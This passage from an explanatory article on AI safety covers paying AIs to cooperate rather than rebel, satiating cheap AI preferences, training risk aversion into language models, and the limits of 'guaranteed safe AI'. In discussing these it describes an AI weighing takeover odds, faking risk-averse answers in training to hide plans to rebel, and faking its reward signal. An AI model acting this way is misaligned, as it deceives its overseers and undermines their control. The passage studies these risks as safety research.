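| 99% | 95% | no payment is enough |

Thornley and MacAskill calculate that $394 comes to about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year. They recommend paying each running copy of an AI, because a copy may not care what the others receive. Paying a million copies 10 cents each would cost $100,000 a day, which is little compared with the value of their work.

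The main limit, shown in the last row of the table, is that the AI must think payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, and a very powerful AI may not. Thornley and MacAskill therefore see the proposal as protection against earlier, weaker systems, which could help make later ones safe. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that such AIs would rebel only when nobody could stop them, so people would lose the warning that a failed rebellion gives. The reply was that people could pay an AI to produce convincing evidence that it or other AIs were misaligned, which would give a similar warning without the damage. This works only if the AI trusts the offer.

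More risk aversion isn't always safer. Suppose an AI can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. If its risk aversion α is 0.01, it cooperates. If α is above about 0.07, it steals, because the chance of getting anything then matters more than the amount.

CARA utility is also bounded above but not below. With α = 0.01, losing $1,000 has a utility of about −22,000, while gaining the universe has a utility of only 1. The AI would turn down the universe if accepting it carried a one-in-10,000 chance of that loss. Forethought acknowledges that such an AI might disobey instructions that slightly raise the risk of something it considers catastrophic, and advises against combining CARA with a goal such as maximising human welfare.

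### Giving an AI what it cheaply wants

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a related proposal in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*. It concerns AI systems that develop a desire their developers didn't intend but could easily satisfy, such as a wish for high scores. A hungry person may steal food, but hunger does little harm where food is cheap and people can get it honestly. Developers could similarly give the AI its high score on every task unless they catch it undermining their control, with a small bonus for good work so that it still makes an effort.

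To find the right payment, developers would offer the AI real choices between a guaranteed payment and a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, adjusting the payment until the AI has no preference. An AI whose only unintended desires are cheap to satisfy should then not try to take over unless it thinks its chance of success is higher than 0.99 times the chance that developers keep their promise. If it thinks there is a 90% chance they will, that limit is about 89%.

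The proposal fails if the AI also has an ambitious goal that nobody has noticed. Satisfying its desire for high scores might then leave it free to pursue that goal. The procedure also depends on the AI revealing what it wants. In two trials with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. It reluctantly chose a donation to charity in one trial and refused both options in the other. That may have been an honest answer, but it left the developer with nothing to offer.

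### Whether training produces the right attitude

Both proposals depend on what AI systems are like. Developers can't test an AI's attitude to risk by giving it a real chance to take over the world, but they can test whether a habit learned with small stakes carries over to larger ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reports such a test on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Before training, the model chose the safe, cooperative option in 2.45% of questions with astronomically high stakes. After training on low-stakes choices, it did so about 65%, 67% or 46% of the time, depending on the training method.

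This is a large improvement, but even with the best method, the model chose something else about a third of the time. A rebellion needs to happen only once, so 67% would be poor protection if the model behaved the same way in real life.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried describing a character instead of training on examples of the test. They wrote a short first-person description of an agent that is "risk-averse, not timid" and has CARA preferences with α = 0.01. For each of two Qwen and two Gemma models, a copy with this description in its instructions then acted as a teacher for a copy without it.

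When Dhoot and colleagues changed the form of the questions, for example by hiding the choice inside a larger task, the best character-trained version of each Qwen model chose correctly about 90% or 95% of the time. Versions trained on the original kind of question chose correctly 46% to 57% of the time. For the Gemma models, training on questions worked as well as character training or better. The larger character-trained Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. The training also had the unintended effect of making all four models favour short-term rewards more.

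These experiments make it plausible that developers can push a model towards risk aversion. They don't show that anyone can set α precisely, and the models were mostly answering questions about imaginary money. Forethought points out that an AI planning to rebel could give risk-averse answers during training to hide its intentions.

### When the model of the world is wrong

An agent can meet all these conditions according to its own model of the world and still fail in practice. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" are meant to make such conditions provable. They require a mathematical model of the world, a precise specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification. Dima and colleagues describe their aspiration-based method as providing a verifiable guarantee of this kind.

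Critics doubt that anyone can write an accurate enough model of something as complicated as a city or a human body, or a specification that covers every serious harm. The proof applies to the model, so it can be correct and still give no protection against something the model leaves out.

Small errors can also build up. Suppose an agent makes tea in 100 steps, and its model gives a 95% chance of success and a 0.1% chance of a fire. At each step, though, there is a 0.1% chance that the outcome differs from the model's prediction. The chance of at least one such surprise is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. If every surprise spoiled the tea, the chance of success would still be about 86%, but if every surprise caused a fire, the chance of a fire would be nearly a hundred times the 0.1% limit.

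A designer can allow for errors like this by requiring a proof that holds for every model within a certain distance of the best one, but this can make the target unattainable. If a 0.1% error at any step might cause a fire, no plan with two or more steps can guarantee a risk of at most 0.1%. The designer then has to show that most errors can't cause fires, for example by using a kettle that switches itself off. This seems possible for a kettle or a railway signal, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for an AI that advises millions of people.

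An agent can also compare what happens with what its model predicted, and stop when they differ too much. This helps when stopping is safe, as it is for a kettle but not for an aeroplane in flight.

The quantilizer depends less on a model of the world, because its limit on expected harm holds however badly it ranks its actions. But it still needs accurate base probabilities for rare, dangerous actions, and these can be as hard to estimate as the chance of a fire.

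### Five designs compared

The table below compares the main designs on these conditions and on three others from earlier sections. A stable agent keeps the same way of making decisions even when it can rewrite itself. A tamper-resistant agent doesn't fake the signal it uses to check whether it has met its target. A competitive agent is useful and durable enough to survive alongside maximisers. The entries assume the plain version of each design, and a designer can fix some of the failures by combining designs. According to Arbital, a safe agent would probably need at least three properties together: mild optimisation, a limit on side effects and a small goal that it can clearly achieve.

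| Requirement | Expected-utility threshold | Capped utility | Quantilizer | Aspiration set | Homeostatic goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copes with a target out of reach | No: the rule doesn't cover this case | Yes: takes the best chance available | Yes: some actions are always in the top fraction | Yes: finds out in advance, if its model is right | Partly: gets as close as it can, but keeps trying |
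| Specifies which plan to take | No: any acceptable plan will do | Yes, but the surest plan may be extreme | Yes: a random draw from trusted actions | Partly: the designer must add safety criteria | Yes, but the steadiest plan may be extreme |
| Lets the task end | Yes, if the target has a deadline | No: more certainty is always better | Usually, if plans in the base distribution end | Yes: the method requires a finite task | No, unless it has a deadline and a tolerance |
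| Limits total demand | No: nothing limits resource use | No: the cap applies to results, not resources | Partly: at most 1/q times typical use on average, for each agent | Partly: limits expected use if resources are a measure, for each agent | Partly: discourages excess if resources have set points, but agents may conflict |
| Deters risky seizures | No: accepts long shots with a high average | Yes, but not safe ones | Only if they are rare in the base distribution | Only with limits on variance or on the chance of harm | Yes, but not safe ones that add protection |
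| Survives errors in its model | No: a plan may only seem acceptable | No: favours plans whose chances it overestimates | Partly: survives bad rankings, but not a bad base distribution | No: errors build up over many steps | Partly: can measure and correct small errors |
| Stability | No: may accept becoming a maximiser | Yes: keeps its goal, and its drive for certainty | Partly: a rewrite is unlikely, but not ruled out | Partly: an upper limit excludes some maximisers, but other rules remain acceptable | Yes: already maximises its own score |
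| Tamper resistance | No: a faked signal is acceptable | No: faking may be the surest way to a full score | Partly: faking is rare if trusted actions seldom include it | No, unless the safety criteria forbid it | No: a faked reading can look perfectly steady |
| Competitiveness | Depends on the target and on which plan it takes | Good up to the cap | Good at tasks people already do, poor at new ones | Limited to tasks with a known, finite model | Survives bad luck with a large reserve, but not rivals that keep growing |
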